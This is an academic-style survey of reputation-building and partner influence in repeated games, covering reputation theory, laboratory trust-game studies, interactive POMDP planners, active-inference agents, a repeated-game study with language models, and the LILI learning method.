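The bound on the firm's payoff holds even if customers never become convinced that the firm is committed. They might expect high effort from an ordinary firm too. Seeing high effort would then teach them nothing about whether the firm is committed, but they would already be willing to buy the expensive product. The calculation does assume that customers update by Bayes' rule. Influencing partners that learn by cruder rules is called strategic teaching.

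### Why generosity cannot win a myopic partner

Building a reputation does not secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each partner plays only one round. A partner who is certain that the planner will cooperate still gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so a perfect reputation for cooperation would only assure him that he can safely exploit the planner. The most the planner could get by committing to one action is 1 a round, from mutual defection, and Fudenberg and Levine's bound guarantees no more than that. A reputation for tit for tat would not help, because the planner would retaliate against a later partner instead of the one who defected.

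A reputation can raise cooperation only if the belief it creates makes cooperating the partner's better choice. This happens in the product-choice game, because a customer who believes the firm works hard does better by buying the expensive product. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner must also expect to meet the planner again and care about what happens then, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues. The petrol station owner's rival will still be competing with her next month, but a motorist passing through has no reason to repay her for last week's low prices.

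### Evidence that is noisy, leaked or erased

The customers above see exactly how much effort the firm made. Suppose instead that the firm is a restaurant whose customers see only whether the meal was good. High effort produces a good meal 90 per cent of the time and low effort 50 per cent. A patient restaurant can still secure an average payoff close to 2 by always working hard, because good meals gradually convince its customers. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003) that such a reputation cannot last forever.

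To see why, take a restaurant whose reputation has reached 99 per cent. If it slacks tonight and the meal is bad, customers will mostly blame bad luck. Even if they expect an ordinary restaurant to slack, one bad meal lowers its reputation only to 95 per cent, and they keep buying the expensive product. Slacking earns the restaurant 3 instead of 2 and barely hurts its reputation, so it slacks from time to time. Over the years, its meals are bad more often than those of a restaurant that always works hard, and customers learn that it is ordinary. From then on, it can average no more than 2 − 0.1/0.4 = 1.75 a round, by a formula Mailath gives.

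This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which is about the average payoff from the first round onward. Most of a discounted average comes from the early rounds, and for any given δ the reputation can disappear after them. With perfect monitoring the reputation need not disappear, because a single round of low effort would reveal that the restaurant is not committed to high effort.

Long-standing firms do seem to keep their reputations, and Wolitzky gives two possible explanations. One is that the firm has a small chance of changing each round, for example because it gets a new owner, so customers can never be sure that it is ordinary. At every later point, a restaurant with a 1 per cent chance of changing each round has the same guarantee as a new one whose reputation starts at one hundredth of the original prior. The other explanation is that customers may forget. In a 2014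 model by Liu and Skrzypacz, customers see only the last few rounds. Their trust rises gradually after each betrayal, and the firm betrays them again once its visible record is clean, so the cycle repeats forever.

Partners may also receive information without the planner doing anything. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2026) study this in the *chain-store game*, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1978. An established shop faces one potential competitor per round for a known number of rounds. If a competitor enters, the shop can fight, which hurts both, or give way. The shop is the planner, and it benefits from a reputation for toughness because it wants its partners, the competitors, to stay out.

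Suppose a competitor enters whenever the probability of a fight is below 1/2. In the last round an ordinary shop would give way, so competitors stay out only if the shop's reputation is at least 1/2. In the round before, an ordinary shop fights just often enough for a fight to raise its reputation to 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of a fight is then μ divided by 1/2, where μ is the shop's reputation before the fight, so competitors stay out if μ is at least 1/4. The threshold halves with each earlier round, and a shop with a reputation of 1 per cent deters all entry until the last six rounds.

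Dilmé and Kolb add news about the shop's type at the end of every round. If the shop is ordinary, the news tends to lower its reputation, even if it always fights. When the news is weak or fighting costs the shop little, competitors still stay out until near the end of a long game. When the news is informative enough and fighting costs more than a certain amount, deterrence fails however patient the shop is. The more patient the shop is, the more it gains from permanent deterrence, but each fight deters competitors only until later news cancels its effect on the shop's reputation.

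Some planners can remove evidence of their past behavior. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) models a firm that can pay to erase records of its actions, as when a seller bribes a customer to delete a bad review. An honest type always supplies high quality and never erases anything. An opportunistic type does whatever is most profitable, and erasing costs it less than supplying high quality. Customers see the remaining reviews but not how many are missing.

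If firms live long enough, being able to erase bad reviews lowers an opportunistic firm's average payoff almost to what it would get if nobody trusted it. Customers expect an honest firm to have built up a long record, so they suspect that a firm with three good reviews has deleted many bad ones. Each new good review therefore raises its reputation only slightly. But because an opportunist can easily preserve its reputation by erasing bad reviews, it will supply high quality only if its prospects improve quickly with each good review. For a long-lived firm, both conditions can hold only if opportunists often give up and reveal themselves. Giving up leaves them with almost nothing, so it can be worthwhile only if continuing is worth almost nothing too. This result holds even if opportunists are rare. It also holds if honest firms show only part of their records, unless customers already think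 honesty likely enough to trust a firm that shows them nothing.

### When looking good requires doing harm

A planner may want a good reputation so badly that it acts against its partners' interests. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a case where this destroys all the gains from the relationship, and *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains the model with the example of a car mechanic. Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made but not whether they were needed.

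Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one −2, and customers start with a 1 per cent suspicion that an honest mechanic is bad. They will hire him as long as this suspicion is below two thirds. If he always does the right job, each engine he replaces doubles the odds that he is bad, and after eight in a row nobody will hire him. Suppose he has replaced seven in a row and the next car also needs a new engine. He loses his business if he replaces it, whereas a tune-up harms one customer but proves that he is honest, since a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. If customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, he does the tune-up when δ is above 3/4.

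The customer foresees this and stays away after seven replacements. The seventh replacement would then make the mechanic lose his business, so he will avoid it by doing an unnecessary tune-up, and customers will stay away after six. The same reasoning applies to each earlier replacement, back to the first customer, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, although he is 99 per cent likely to be honest.

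Ely, Fudenberg and Levine identify the features that make this possible in *When is Reputation Bad?*. The partners can decline to take part, and any behaviour that would make them want to take part might also be read as a sign that the planner is bad. Adding a type that always does the right repair helps only if it is much more likely than the bad type. The owner in the price war does not face this problem, because her high prices do not look like the conduct of someone who wants the war to continue. According to Ely and Välimäki, the losses can also be avoided if the partners have long-run aims. A regular customer, for example, has a reason to keep hiring the mechanic to learn about him.

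### Patient partners and partners with alternatives

A partner who cares about the future can gain from cooperation, but he is harder to convince. He needs to know how the planner will respond if he changes his own behaviour, and a long record may contain no evidence about this. The rival may have watched the owner keep her price high for months while he undercut her, and still suspect that she will start a worse price war as soon as he raises his. If that suspicion stops him from ever raising his price, he can't find out whether it is correct.

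According to Wolitzky's account of the theory, Klaus Schmidt showed in 1993 that a planner facing a patient partner can still guarantee itself the benefit of being committed to an action if the planner is much more patient than the partner and the action holds the partner to the lowest payoff that anyone could force on him. The partner then has nothing to fear from a change in the planner's behaviour, so he gives his best reply to that action.

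Fighting meets Schmidt's condition in the chain-store game, because a competitor who expects a fight gets no more than he would by staying out. High effort doesn't meet it in the product-choice game, because it gives the customer 3 when the firm could hold him to 1. Only low effort meets the condition in that game, and it guarantees the firm only 1, the same payoff it had without a reputation. A patient partner therefore hinders a reputation for toughness less than a reputation for generosity.

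Noise, which wears reputations down in the restaurant example, can help here. If every act has some chance of looking like any other, the partner will sometimes see how the planner responds to behaviour he did not intend, and he will eventually learn its whole strategy. The planner can then secure the full benefit of commitment. A planner can also teach its partner what his choices lead to by imitating a type that punishes him for not cooperating.

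When the two players are equally patient, reputation may fail even if their interests coincide. Cripps and Thomas studied a game in 1997 in which each player gets 1 if both choose a certain action and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to that action. The game has equilibria in which both players, though patient, get almost nothing. The smaller the chance of commitment, the longer a player has to keep choosing the action to convince the other, and both can find it best to wait. The petrol station owners, who probably discount the future at similar rates, are closer to this case than to a firm facing passing customers.

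A partner may also be able to replace the planner. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models a series of short-sighted voters who each decide whether to keep the current officeholder or draw a new one. Some politicians always work hard, and the rest are opportunists who would rather shirk but want to stay in office. The voters see only noisy evidence of effort.

If effort is a small burden, the evidence is good and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which everyone works in every round. But there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking, however long the game lasts. In these, voters sometimes dismiss a politician who is more likely than average to be a good type, because they expect an opportunist with his record to shirk more than a newcomer would. If these conditions are too weak to sustain constant effort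 from everyone, the long-run outcome is better, because in every equilibrium voters eventually dismiss every opportunist they meet and find a good politician, whom they keep forever. Lasting cooperation then comes from finding a different planner and doesn't depend on any opportunist keeping up a reputation.

### Laboratory tests

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) used a lending game similar to the multi-round trust game that neuroscientists later adopted. A borrower met a new lender in each of eight rounds. The lender gained 40 if a loan was repaid, lost 100 if it was not, and got 10 by refusing to lend. An ordinary borrower got 150 by defaulting and 60 by repaying. In several sessions, one borrower in three had payoffs that made repaying the better choice. The lenders knew this proportion but not which kind of borrower they faced.

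In theory, a lender in this game should lend if the chance of repayment is at least 110/140, or 0.786. As in the chain-store game, the reputation a borrower needs is this threshold raised to the power of the number of rounds left, including the current one. That is 0.30 with five rounds left, which is below the starting reputation of 1/3, and 0.38 with four left. The theory therefore predicts that lenders will always lend in the first four rounds. It also predicts that ordinary borrowers will repay in the first three rounds and begin to default occasionally in the fourth, and that lenders will sometimes refuse after that.

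Once the subjects had practised, their play roughly followed this pattern. The main difference was that they behaved as if there were more honest borrowers than the experimenters had created. Camerer and Weigelt estimated that lenders gave a borrower with ordinary payoffs about a 17 per cent chance of repaying anyway, and called this belief a "homemade prior". The belief is plausible, but fitting the estimate to the results also makes the theory easier to confirm.

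Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), tested the model of Kreps and colleagues more directly by changing what people had reason to believe. Their subjects played 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In one condition they kept the same partner for ten rounds, and in another they changed partners every round, which left them no chance to build a reputation. In two further conditions, they played ten-round games with a 50 per cent or 0.1 per cent chance that the other player was a computer using tit for tat.

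People cooperated more when they kept the same partner, and most of all when there was an even chance of meeting the computer. The second result is better evidence for the reputation model, because people who keep the same partner might cooperate for many reasons, while the model specifically predicts more cooperation when the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player is larger. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the model predicted behaviour well. But some people kept cooperating with strangers they would not meet again, which the model cannot explain if players care only about their own payoffs. Real altruists may therefore be part of the reason it is rational for others to imitate them.

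Later evidence is less supportive of the idea that players start with a fixed prior and calculate from it. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one with games of four or eight rounds and two sets of payoffs. People cooperated more at the start when the game was longer or cooperation was less risky. With experience, most came to use threshold strategies, cooperating until a certain round as long as the other player did, and defecting from then on. In every version of the game, the first defection in pairs that had established cooperation came earlier as players gained experience.

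This pattern explains why earlier studies seemed to disagree. In long games with favourable payoffs, more people learn to begin by cooperating, so the average round of the first defection can move later even while cooperating pairs break down earlier. If the prior stayed fixed, the breakdown should settle at a stable point near the end. Instead it keeps moving earlier, which looks more like people learning to defect just before their partners do, as backward induction would suggest. Reputation could still explain this if people are also learning how few of their partners are committed to tit for tat, since that would lower the prior and make cooperation break down earlier too. The change was slow enough that much cooperation remained when the experiments ended.

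## Planning with a model of how the partner sees the planner

Playing a reputation equilibrium can require many steps of reasoning about what the other player thinks. Hula and colleagues cite an estimate that people in many games reason about each other for an average of only about one and a half steps. A planner that faces such a partner, or whose own reasoning is limited, needs a model of limited reasoning.

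### Beliefs about beliefs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the POMDP to an *interactive POMDP*, whose hidden state includes a model of the partner. This model may represent the partner as a complete decision-maker with its own preferences and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the planner.

To keep this from going on forever, the modeller sets a finite number of levels. In the numbering that Hula and colleagues use, an agent at level −1 reacts to its situation and has no model of anyone. An agent at level *l* has a belief over

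Sₗ = S × Θₗ₋₁,

where S is the set of ordinary states of the world and Θₗ₋₁ is the set of possible partners one level down. The levels give the petrol station owner different questions to ask about her rival.

| Owner's level | How she models her rival | What she can ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | He has preferences but does not learn about her | Does he want profit or market share? |
| 1 | He is also learning about her | What will he conclude from a week of high prices? |
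| 2 | He also knows that she is learning about him | Is he matching my price only to make me trust him? |

An owner at level 0 can learn about her rival but sees no way to change what he thinks of her. At level 1 she can plan to influence his belief, and at level 2 she can suspect him of trying to influence hers.

After each round, the planner updates its belief in three steps:

1. For each possible partner, it works out how likely that partner was to make the move it made. This means solving the partner's own planning problem.
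2. It updates the probability of each possible partner by Bayes' rule.
3. Within each possible partner, it updates the partner's belief, using the planner's own last move as the evidence.

The planner predicts its influence through the third step. The first step means this prediction takes a lot of computation, because a level 2 planner has to solve the problem of a level 1 partner, who is solving the problem of a level 0 planner. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the work by representing beliefs at every level with random samples. This makes the number of possible beliefs easier to handle, but the number of possible plans remains a problem.

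### The trust game

Hula and colleagues apply the interactive POMDP to a game that neuroscientists have used with hundreds of pairs of people. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and chooses how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee chooses how much of the tripled amount to return. Real investors send about half of their units, although they would never send anything if both players cared only about money and reasoned backwards from the last round.

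To explain why trustees return money even in the last round, the model gives each player a *guilt* parameter, α, which measures how much the player dislikes being ahead:

utility = own payoff − α × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

The table applies this formula to a trustee who has received 60 units because the investor sent everything. Hula and colleagues use three values of α and call the resulting types greedy, pragmatic and guilty.

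| Trustee returns | Payoffs (investor, trustee) | Greedy (α = 0) | Pragmatic (α = 0.4) | Guilty (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 60 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 10, 50 | 50 | 34 | 10 |
| 20 | 20, 40 | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 | 30, 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40, 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

While the trustee is ahead, each unit it returns lowers its payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so its utility changes by 2α − 1. The trustee therefore prefers an even split if α is above 1/2 and prefers to keep everything if α is below 1/2. The pragmatic type is the most interesting for a theory of influence because it would rather keep the money, but an even split lowers its utility by only 6, compared with 30 for the greedy type.

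The players do not always choose the best option. The model makes the probability of each choice proportional to e^(Q/3), where Q is the choice's expected total utility over the rounds the player considers. A trustee who considers only the current round and receives 60 units returns half with a probability of about 93 per cent if it is guilty, 7 per cent if it is pragmatic and almost zero if it is greedy.

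If an investor starts from equal probabilities, sends 20 and gets half back, Bayes' rule would therefore make it 93 per cent sure that the trustee is guilty. Hula and colleagues use an approximation that changes beliefs more slowly. They give each type a score of 1 at the start, then add the probability of that type taking each observed action. After the same return, the investor is only 48 per cent sure.

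An investor who sends only 5 learns nothing about such a trustee's guilt. The trustee receives 15 and the investor has kept 15, so the trustee cannot end up with more than the investor, and all three types respond the same way. The investor has to risk more to find out which type it faces.

### When looking ahead is useless

Each player also has a planning horizon of 0, 2 or 7 later rounds, and future rewards within the horizon count in full. Hula and colleagues prove that a level 0 trustee gains nothing from a longer horizon. Such a trustee believes that the investor is at level −1 and does not learn. Every round starts afresh with 20 units, and the trustee cannot change the investor's preferences. The trustee therefore expects that what it returns today will not affect what the investor sends later. Since every act has the same expected future value, the trustee chooses the one with the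 highest utility this round.

Even a very patient level 0 trustee has no reason to build the investor's trust, because it does not believe that the investor is learning about it. That belief requires level 1.

A level 1 investor knows that the trustee is learning, but the trustee makes no use of what it learns, so the investor behaves like one at level 0. For the same reason, a level 2 trustee behaves like one at level 1. Hula and colleagues therefore need to study only investors at levels 0 and 2 and trustees at levels 0 and 1.

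### Searching the possible futures

Even after the model reduces the players' options to five investments and five rates of return, each round has 21 possible outcomes, and a ten-round game can go in about 17 trillion ways. Hula and colleagues avoid examining them all by using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which estimates the value of each move from simulated games:

1. Draw a type for the partner at random, according to the planner's current belief, and treat it as true for this simulation.
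2. Play forward, choosing mostly moves that did well in earlier simulations but also trying moves that have had few trials.
3. On reaching a history that no earlier simulation has reached, play on to the planning horizon with a crude rule.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for every move along the way.

The simulated partner has to update its beliefs as it plays, because the planner's moves affect the partner's later moves through those beliefs. With 25,000 simulations, the program took less than two minutes to choose a first move. The probabilities it gave to each option were within about 0.1 of their final values, even for a player looking nine rounds ahead. Players looking seven rounds ahead behaved almost exactly like those looking nine rounds ahead, and the calculation for them took half as long.

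### Coaxing to cooperation and to exploitation

*Coaxing* means returning more than a fair share to draw a wary partner into cooperating. A guilty trustee that considers only the current round does not coax. If the investor sends 10, this trustee receives 30 and returns 10, leaving both with 20. The investor could have had 20 by sending nothing, so it has no reason to send more next time. A trustee that coaxes might return 15, leaving the investor with 25 and keeping 15. In the simulations, guilty trustees at level 1 returned much more than those at level 0, and this persuaded even pragmatic investors to cooperate.

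Pragmatic trustees also coax, but they do it to exploit the investor later. When Hula and colleagues paired a far-sighted pragmatic trustee at level 1 with a guilty investor at level 0, the investor believed almost until the end that the trustee was guilty. A far-sighted investor at level 2 lost less. It accounted for the possibility that the trustee was acting generously to influence it, stayed unsure of the trustee's type, and cut its investments soon after the returns fell.

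A trustee who looks only two rounds ahead is bad at this kind of deception. A pragmatic trustee immediately gains 6 in utility by keeping all 60 units instead of returning half. It could lose 30 or more in each later round when the investor sends nothing, but the investor's belief changes slowly, so much of the loss may come after the two rounds the trustee considers. The short-sighted trustee therefore exploits the investor too early and builds much less trust than a far-sighted one.

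A longer planning horizon can beat deeper reasoning. Hula and colleagues paired a guilty level 2 investor who looked two rounds ahead with a pragmatic level 1 trustee who looked seven rounds ahead. The investor could reason about deception, but the trustee still exploited it for almost the entire game. This is probably because players in this model assume their partner looks as far ahead as they do. The investor would expect a pragmatic trustee to betray it early, so it would take a trustee who stays generous for several rounds to be the guilty type.

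Coaxing does not always sustain cooperation between greedy players. Two greedy players at high levels began by cooperating, but the trustee took so much that cooperation usually broke down quickly and did not recover.

### What fits to human play can show

Hula and colleagues also fitted the model to games between 195 pairs of people (the groups they list add up to 193). The investors were healthy volunteers. The trustees were anonymous healthy volunteers, healthy volunteers who had met the investor briefly, people with borderline personality disorder, or healthy people whose social and economic background matched the patients'. For each player, the researchers looked for the level, guilt and horizon that made the observed moves most likely.

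The fitted model gave an average probability of about 31 per cent to the choices people made, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five options. An earlier version with a fixed horizon of two rounds had not predicted trustees significantly better than guessing. Investors facing patients or trustees from the matched group had significantly shorter fitted horizons than investors facing anonymous healthy trustees.

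A fitted horizon can depend on the partner as well as the person, however. Hula and colleagues tested their method on simulated players whose settings they knew. It recovered guilt reliably, but it often misclassified far-sighted investors as short-sighted when the trustee was short-sighted. An investor gains nothing by looking far ahead with an erratic trustee, so the two kinds of investor make similar choices. The short horizons fitted to investors facing patients could mean that those investors stopped planning, or that planning no longer made a difference.

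The model also assumes that players infer only each other's guilt and make fixed assumptions about the partner's level and horizon, so fitting it cannot show whether people try to judge how far ahead their partner is looking. A good fit also does not prove that people think in nested levels. Hula and colleagues acknowledge that a model with many more partner types and no hierarchy could in principle produce the same behaviour. They prefer the hierarchy partly because an earlier study found differences in brain activity between people whose play suggested high and low levels of reasoning.

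### Irritation and repair

In the original interactive POMDP, an agent can change its partner's beliefs by giving the partner evidence, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume the agent cannot directly manipulate how the partner makes decisions. Real investors fit this assumption poorly. Some cut their investment to zero after one poor return, which the 2015 model seldom predicted.

*A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets players become irritated. An irritated player feels no guilt, ignores what it has learned about the partner and considers only the current round. Each player has an irritation weight, *v*, which starts at 0 and gives the probability of acting this way. It rises by ζ, up to a maximum of 1, when the partner's move is worse than the player expected, and falls by ζ when the move is better. The planner's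 actions can now change the partner's disposition as well as its beliefs.

In one simulation, the investor had ζ = 0.5 and the researchers made the trustee return too little in round 2. The investor's *v* rose to 0.5, and the investor cut its next investment. A trustee that knew investors could become irritated interpreted the cut as a sign of irritation and made a generous return in round 4, after which cooperation recovered. When the trustee did not know about irritation, it failed to restore cooperation. The investor's *v* then rose to 1, its investments stayed low, and both players earned far less than they could have.

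The researchers also added a parameter for investors who value the money they keep more than the money they get back. With both changes, the model gave a typical probability of 43 per cent to investors' choices and 47 per cent to trustees' choices. In one real game, an investor twice sent nothing after a poor return. The old model gave these refusals probabilities of 11 and 13.5 per cent, and the new one gave them 43 and 53 per cent.

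This model offers an explanation for why cooperation often breaks down when the trustee has borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable relationships and sudden losses of trust. Brooks King-Casas and colleagues found in 2008 that investors paired with such trustees sent considerably less in the second half of the game. Healthy trustees tended to respond to a falling investment by coaxing the investor to send more. Many of the patients did not, so a small drop in trust often became a complete breakdown.

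When Hula, Vilares and colleagues fitted their model to the same 93 pairs, they found two possible reasons for a trustee not to coax. Some trustees had no guilt and exploited the investor deliberately. Others provoked investors by accident because they were unaware that investors could become irritated. At least one of these descriptions applied to 60 per cent of the patients and 29 per cent of the healthy comparison group. Once the researchers separated these trustees from the rest, the games of patients and healthy trustees no longer differed significantly. The researchers defined this category after seeing which parameters differed in the same data, so although the difference survived their correction for multiple comparisons, it needs testing on new players.

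In the 2018 fit, investors facing patients did not have significantly shorter planning horizons than those facing healthy trustees. This did not exactly repeat the earlier comparison, because it left out the anonymous group, which had differed from both. Still, some of the behavior attributed to short-sightedness in the first model may have come from irritation or risk aversion.

### Do some people plan further ahead?

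Researchers have also used the trust game to test whether upbringing affects planning. In *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018) tested people from the Abecedarian Project, which began in North Carolina in the 1970s. It had randomly assigned children from poor families to five years of intensive early education or to a control group given only basic support, such as health care and nutrition. Of the original 111 children, 78 played the game as investors in middle age, as did 252 adults from Roanoke, Virginia, who were outside the project.

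The people who received the education had an average fitted horizon of 2.45 rounds, which was significantly longer than the Roanoke group's 2.01 but not significantly longer than the 2.08 of the project's own control group. Only the comparison with the control group was based on random assignment, since the Roanoke group differed in other ways, including where its members grew up. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they invested or earned. The study therefore provides weak evidence that early education lengthens planning, and no evidence that longer planning led to more cooperation.

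*Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* (Reiter, Hula and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, found that trust can grow without any change in planning. Its 570 participants, aged 14 to 25, played as investors twice, about eighteen months apart. Investments rose with age and between the two sessions. Of the model's seven parameters, only aversion to social risk changed significantly. Participants seem to have invested more because they minded the risk less, not because they had become better at predicting how the trustee would respond.

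In both studies the trustee was a computer program based on the decisions of earlier human trustees, although the participants did not know this. Participants therefore all had similar partners, but none of them could influence a real person's cooperation.

### Artificial agents that simulate their partners

Some recent artificial agents plan with similar models. *Active inference* is a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions it expects to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent with separate beliefs about the world and about what another agent believes. When it plans, it repeatedly predicts the other agent's next action, chooses its own, and works out what each would then observe and believe.

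In one test, two agents had to swap opposite corners of a 3 × 3 grid. Without a model of the other's beliefs, both took the shortest route through the centre, collided and got stuck. When one agent had the model, it predicted that the other would use the centre and went around. In another test, both agents knew where one apple was, and the agent with the model searched elsewhere, so both found food. In both tests, the agent with the model cooperated by predicting what the other would do and adjusting its own behaviour, without needing to change the other's disposition.

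In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) study the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests conflict, with the same payoffs as the rest of this report. Their agent infers how strongly its partner tends to cooperate and to reciprocate, and how much weight the partner gives to others' payoffs. The agent weights its partner's payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ.

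Pairs of selfish agents (λ = 0) never cooperated, whether or not they could infer these things about their partner. Pairs with λ = 0.6 that could make the same inferences cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. But an agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that always defected, and earned about 5 less per round than that partner. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that predicting a partner does not produce cooperation unless the agent also cares about the partner's payoff.

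This conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because the agents in that comparison considered only the current round, where defection is the better choice for a selfish agent whatever it predicts its partner will do. In the same paper, agents with λ = 0.3 cooperated with tit for tat in 47 per cent of rounds when they considered one round and in 95 per cent when they considered two. Their average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93.

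Even a completely selfish agent has a reason to cooperate here. Suppose its partner plays tit for tat and is about to cooperate. Over two undiscounted rounds, cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. The agent therefore cooperates now and plans to defect next round. But when that round comes, it looks two rounds ahead again and postpones defecting. Looking two rounds ahead is enough because tit for tat responds in the next round. The short-sighted trustee failed with an investor whose beliefs changed over several rounds, so how far ahead a planner needs to look depends partly on how quickly its partner responds.

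Looking further ahead did not help with every partner. When an agent with λ = 0.3 played a similar agent that considered only the current round, extending the first agent's horizon from one round to three lowered mutual cooperation from 19.5 to 14.1 per cent. The partner's next move hardly depended on the first agent's last move, so an agent that looked ahead could predict that cooperating would gain it little.

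Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tests a related idea with a language model. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played five repeated games, each for at least 200 rounds. They used one of three procedures:

- The model chose an action directly, without written reasoning.
- It predicted the other player's next action and then chose its own.
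- It inferred the other player's strategy from the record of play, simulated how the game would continue under different strategies of its own, and chose the best.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the pairs that inferred strategies and simulated the future were on the intended cooperative path 99.5 per cent of the time in rounds 190 to 200. For pairs using either of the simpler procedures, the figure was zero, as they had settled on mutual defection. Predicting the next action was not enough because it left out how the model's own action would affect later actions.

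When the models had to learn their payoffs from noisy rewards, simulation still led to the cooperative path 72.7 per cent of the time. Predicting one step ahead did so 15 per cent of the time, and choosing directly never did. Kang also proves that agents that infer strategies and plan in this way eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires, among other things, that each agent's list of possible strategies include the one the other player is using. It does not establish which equilibrium the agents will reach, and they could end up in mutual defection.

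The instructions helped produce the cooperative result. They described a cooperative strategy that temporarily punished defection, and told each copy to expect the other to follow it. Kang did this to separate the ability to carry out such a strategy from the problem of agreeing on one. The copies therefore began with a favourable belief about their partner, which a coaxing trustee needs several rounds to create in its own partner.

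## Learning a partner's hidden strategy from experience

In the trust-game models, researchers give players a list of possible partners, with their levels of guilt and rules for updating beliefs. The petrol station owner has no such list, only her own records of the prices she posted, how many customers came and what she earned. Xie and colleagues developed LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), a method that lets a planner learn from similar records. It uses only the planner's own states, actions and rewards to learn which strategies the partner uses and how the planner's behaviour changes them.

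### How LILI works

The two agents meet many times, and each encounter lasts a fixed number of steps. LILI assumes that the partner's strategy changes only between encounters. Let zᵢ be the partner's strategy in encounter i, and τᵢ the record of the planner's observations, actions and rewards in that encounter. The next strategy, zᵢ₊₁, depends on zᵢ and τᵢ.

The planner never sees z, so it has no correct answers to learn from. Xie and colleagues solve this problem with two neural networks. The *encoder* turns the record of the last encounter into a vector of eight numbers, which serves as the predicted strategy for the next one. The *decoder* takes this vector, together with the planner's state and action at each step of the new encounter, and predicts the next state and the reward. The researchers train both networks to maximise

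Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, zᵢ), where zᵢ = encoder(τᵢ₋₁).

This sums the log probability that the decoder gave to what happened at every step of every encounter. The encoder produces the vector from one encounter and the decoder uses it to predict the next, so the encoder learns to forecast the partner's strategy rather than describe what the partner just did.

A third network, the policy π(a | s, zᵢ), chooses actions based on the current state and the forecast. Reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

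Σᵢ δⁱ · E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zᵢ) ].

The inner sum is the reward from one encounter, and the outer sum adds the discounted rewards of all encounters. After each encounter, the planner stores a record of it, draws pairs of consecutive encounters from memory and uses them to adjust all the networks.

Influence arises even though neither objective includes a term for it. The planner's actions in encounter i become part of τᵢ, which affects zᵢ₊₁ and therefore the rewards available in encounter i + 1. If accepting a lower reward in one encounter makes the partner easier to deal with in the next, the outer sum credits the earlier actions with the later gain. Some earlier methods gave agents a bonus for affecting one another's actions. LILI needs no such bonus, and its planner has no incentive to influence a partner unless doing so raises the planner's own reward.

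### Trapping a target and blocking a puck

In one simulation, the planner moves around a plane and earns more the closer it gets to a target hidden on a circle. After each encounter, the target moves one step clockwise if the planner finished inside the circle and one step counterclockwise if it finished outside. The planner always starts off-centre, so some parts of the circle are closer to its starting point than others.

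Xie and colleagues compared LILI with a version that maximises the reward of each encounter alone. That version learned to predict where the target would be and went straight there. Full LILI learned to stop short of the target or overshoot it, which made the target step back and forth near the planner's starting point. Full LILI's average reward was −0.72, close to the −0.54 of a planner that could see the target. An ordinary reinforcement learner with no model of the target averaged about −5. Missing the target is an investment in the sense used earlier, because it lowers the reward in this encounter but shortens the journey in the next.

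The researchers also had two robot arms play air hockey. One arm shot at the left, middle or right of the goal. After each shot it changed its aim, choosing a side away from where the other arm had just blocked. The blocking arm was the planner, and it earned 1 point for a block and an extra point if the shot was on the left. When it moved at random, it blocked 18 per cent of shots. The ordinary learner specialised in one half of the goal and blocked 44 per cent, while LILI blocked 91 per cent.

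When the planner maximised each encounter's reward alone, the striker spread its shots evenly over the three targets, and the planner earned an average of 1.00 per shot. Full LILI drew 41 per cent of shots to the left and earned 1.15. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so no planner could have drawn more than 50 per cent of shots to the left. In three other simulations, all of the partner's strategies were equally good for the planner, so influencing the partner could not increase the reward, and the two versions performed equally well.

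In a pilot study, full LILI was too brittle to play against people. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which worked against a precise robot but failed more often when people shot imperfectly. Xie and colleagues therefore tested the version without influence against one expert player. That version blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the ordinary learner. This is some evidence that the method can predict a person's next strategy, but the test did not show whether it can change that strategy.

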